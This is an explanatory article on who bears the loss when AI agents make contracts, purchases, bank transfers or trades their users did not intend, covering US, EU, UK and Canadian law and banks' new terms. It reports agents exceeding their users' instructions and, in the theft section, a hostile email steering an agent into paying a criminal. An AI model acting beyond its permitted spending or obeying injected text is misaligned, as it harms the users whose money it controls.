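Whoever pays for errors has the strongest reason to check for them. In the earlier example of bank transfers, a 50-cent review prevented an average loss of $4.50. If the bank had to refund all but $50 of each $5,000 loss, the same review would save the user only 4.5 cents, and a sensible user would stop checking. The errors would cost as much as before, but the bank would pay for nearly all of them, so it would want to check the transfers itself or block the agent.

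### A promise the user didn't intend

Suppose an agent sells its user's keyboard for $40 when the user wanted $70. In most of the United States, the user is probably bound by that price. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Such a program can make a contract with a person, and two such programs can make a contract with each other even if no person knew the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results.

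If the user refuses to hand over the keyboard and the buyer pays $70 for a similar one, the buyer could in principle claim the $30 difference. Hardly anyone sues over $30, so the usual penalty is a bad rating, like the one the seller received in the Muse Marketplace case. A business whose agent promises the same discount to a thousand customers risks a larger loss.

UETA settles whether software can make a contract, but not when a user can get out of one that the software made by mistake. Ordinary contract law often releases a party if the other side knew, or should have known, about the mistake. A customer who demanded the free wedding cake that a bakery's agent had promised might therefore lose, but a buyer offered a keyboard for $40 would have no reason to suspect a mistake. UETA's own rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, but it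 doesn't clearly help a user whose own agent made the mistake.

Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software, and upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its prices in advance.

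The best-known case about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned wrong information rather than a contract the chatbot made. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline negligent for failing to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

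The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. But its reasoning should worry any business that lets an agent answer customers, because the airline lost even though the correct policy was on another page of the same website. It is less clear that a private person would owe strangers the same care.

### The wrong item

If an agent orders size 9 shoes instead of size 10, the shop has done nothing wrong by sending them. An American user then depends on the shop's returns policy. Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days for any reason, so the same mistake may cost them only the return postage. That right doesn't cover hotel rooms or travel tickets for fixed dates, which people also ask agents to book.

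Card disputes help mainly when someone other than the agent is at fault. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. In the US, two sets of federal rules apply, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account:

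| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | The customer owes at most $50 | The customer's share depends on how soon they report it |
| The seller sent the wrong item | The customer can dispute it as a billing error | Not an error under Regulation E, though the card network's own rules may help |
| The agent ordered the wrong item | The customer pays, unless the seller takes it back | The same |
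| The agent spent more than the user allowed | Depends on state law about authority | The customer pays, under the usual reading of Regulation E |

A credit card is therefore the safer choice for an agent's shopping, but neither card protects a user from an agent that chooses badly.

The user may also have to prove what the agent had permission to buy, since a bank may see what the agent spent but not the user's instructions. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each approval, which could settle such a dispute for or against the user. Someone who approved a second hotel booking by fingerprint, for example, will find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

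### Money sent to the wrong person

The outcome of most disputes over transfers from American bank accounts depends on whether the transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, sets out the test in *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the customer received no benefit.

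An exception applies to people the customer gave a means of access, such as a card or password. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission to make transfers. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

That comment was not written with software in mind, and an agent is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case the customer started the transfer and it does not count as unauthorised. Or it could treat the company running the agent as the person who received the password, in which case the exception applies. Under either reading, the customer bears the loss from an ordinary mistake.

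Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, looks for arguments that might help the customer, using the example of an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets at McDonald's. A customer who received the nuggets would struggle to show that they got no benefit from the purchase. Lande also asks whether a company obtains a card number by fraud if it leads the customer to believe that its agent won't make such mistakes. That argument would probably need evidence of deception, because a product that sometimes fails isn't necessarily a fraud.

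Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers, but this probably doesn't help much when the mistake is the agent's. The bank must correct its own errors, such as sending $4,800 when the agent ordered $480. If the agent ordered $4,800 by mistake, the bank followed its instructions.

A customer who discovers a mistake should therefore tell the bank promptly that the agent no longer has permission. Suppose an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account on Monday, the customer notifies the bank on Tuesday, and the agent sends another $5,000 on Wednesday. If the agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access, the customer bears Monday's loss, but Wednesday's transfer is unauthorised. Notice by telephone is enough under federal regulations (eCFR). Changing the password as well would prevent the second transfer.

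### Theft through an agent

The customer is much better protected when a criminal steals a password from the company behind the agent. The CFPB's FAQs describe a customer who shares account details with a business, and a thief who hacks that business and takes money from the account. The bureau treats the theft as an unauthorised transfer because the thief never had the customer's permission, even though the business did.

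Once a transfer counts as unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it, as Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. For a lost or stolen card or password, the customer owes at most $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they fail to report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, they can lose everything stolen after the 60 days. Under the CFPB's commentary, carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

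Prompt injection falls between a mistake and a theft. If a hostile email makes an agent pay a criminal, the criminal had neither authority nor the password. A bank could argue that the customer is liable because the customer's own agent made the payment and went beyond its instructions. The customer could cite another of the CFPB's examples, in which a thief hacks into a phone and pays with the victim's mobile wallet. That transfer is unauthorised even though the thief used the victim's own device. The customer seems to have the better argument, because in both cases a criminal takes control of something the customer had set up to make payments. But the CFPB's examples involve hacking, and a court might not treat a persuasive email as hacking.

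### Banks rewrite their terms

Several banks have told customers that they are responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, without waiting for a court to decide. Citi, PNC and Citizens did so in November 2026, after JPMorgan and Bank of America announced similar policies in October, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Citi's terms go furthest on theft, because if an outside agent leaks a customer's login or a criminal hacks the agent, the customer is responsible for what the criminal does.

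These terms may protect banks less than they appear to, because federal law bars any agreement that waives a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. This makes little difference for ordinary mistakes, since the commentary already puts most of those losses on the customer. But Citi's term on hacking appears to conflict with the CFPB's example of a hacked business. The CFPB's FAQs explain the law but are not law themselves, so a court could disagree with them. Banks also cannot dismiss every complaint about an agent without looking into it, because Regulation E requires a prompt investigation once a customer reports an error.

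Citi doesn't apply the extra liability to customers who use its own agents. This exemption may give them little added protection, because a mistaken transfer by the bank's own software would probably count as the bank's error anyway. But it still gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent, even if another company's is better.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators had begun to examine banks' terms for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting the losses to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that financial services lawyers expect lawsuits.

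Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it thinks a person should approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The bank may therefore not let an agent make payments alone until it has settled who is liable for the agent's errors, even if the agent is reliable enough to do so.

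Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The scheme is for people who were deceived, and it is unclear whether it would cover someone whose agent was deceived.

### Losses from trading

If a customer tells an agent to trade and its choices lose money, the customer bears the loss, as with any investment. It is harder to say who should pay when the agent does something the customer never asked for. If an agent turns "Buy $200 of Ford stock" into an order for $2,000 and the shares fall 10% before anyone notices, the customer loses $200 instead of $20. Regulation E doesn't cover this loss, because it excludes payments made mainly to buy or sell securities.

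Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents since May 2026, and under its terms customers assume all the risk of those agents' trades. The company doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood also has its own product from September, Robinhood Agents. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports Robinhood's position that hosting an agent isn't investment advice, and that what the agent suggests or does is like what a user might get from asking the internet or a friend.

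The comparison with a friend is weak for the newer product, because a friend doesn't place the order, and Robinhood chooses which models to offer, runs the software around them and charges for most of them. The stronger argument for Robinhood is that the customer sets the strategy and the limits, and can insist on approving every trade. It matters a great deal whether the agent's output counts as a recommendation, because American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Even if that duty applied, a customer who lost money would have to show that the broker had failed in it.

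On 23 June 2026, before Robinhood launched its own agents, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent 13 questions about agent trading to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size, approval of trades or a process for customer disputes.

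The letter to the SEC set a deadline of 31 July for answers, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by 13 August. In May, before the letter arrived, SEC chairman Paul Atkins praised the way the agency had made room for electronic trading in the 1990s with a lighter set of rules (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, 2026). His remarks suggest he would rather adapt the rules to agents than ban agents, but they don't establish whether a customer has to pay for an agent's mistaken order.

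FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has described the problem but has not said who bears the loss. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 report on risks to the industry, warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. These warnings to brokers create no right to compensation.

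FINRA's existing rules may matter more. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) says they still apply when a member firm uses AI in its business. An agent that a broker hosts in its own app looks more like the firm's use of AI than one that a customer brings from elsewhere, so Robinhood could have more responsibility for the September product than for the May one. Anyone who wants to test this will probably have to go to arbitration, which most brokers' contracts require. One arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later arbitrators, so the answer may stay unclear for years.

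### Should the agent's maker pay?

At the panel PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the loss on the company best able to reduce the error rate. A provider can study thousands of failures and fix the model or the harness, while a user can only check one payment at a time. The provider can also spread rare losses over many customers.

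A provider that refunded every mistake would attract false claims from people who regretted a purchase, and users would have less reason to set sensible limits. The refunds could also be expensive. If one transfer in 1,000 went wrong and each error lost $5,000, refunds would cost an average of $5 per transfer, or $100 a month for someone who makes 20 transfers a month. If software capped each loss at $500, the cost would fall to $10 a month. Providers are therefore more likely to offer refund guarantees first for agents with tight spending limits.

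Current terms of service mostly leave the loss with the user. OpenAI's US terms of use in 2025 limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was more. For a customer paying $20 a month, that is $240, which may not cover one mistaken payment to a plumber. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and some countries' consumer laws restrict them.

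American Express, by contrast, is introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to purchases that AI agents make with its cards, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. It comes with a system meant to verify what the user intended. Without such a system, a card company can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. The protection's value to a particular user will depend on which agents and errors it covers.

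### Changes to the law

In the United States, most changes so far are only proposals. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance in 2026, while a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to address them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in a 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the law*, that autonomous systems might cause harm for which nobody is legally liable, but the paper did not change the law. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability the same year.

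The EU has, however, extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A consumer must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A consumer might therefore have a claim against the maker of an agent that permanently destroyed years of private email, but not one that paid a bill twice.
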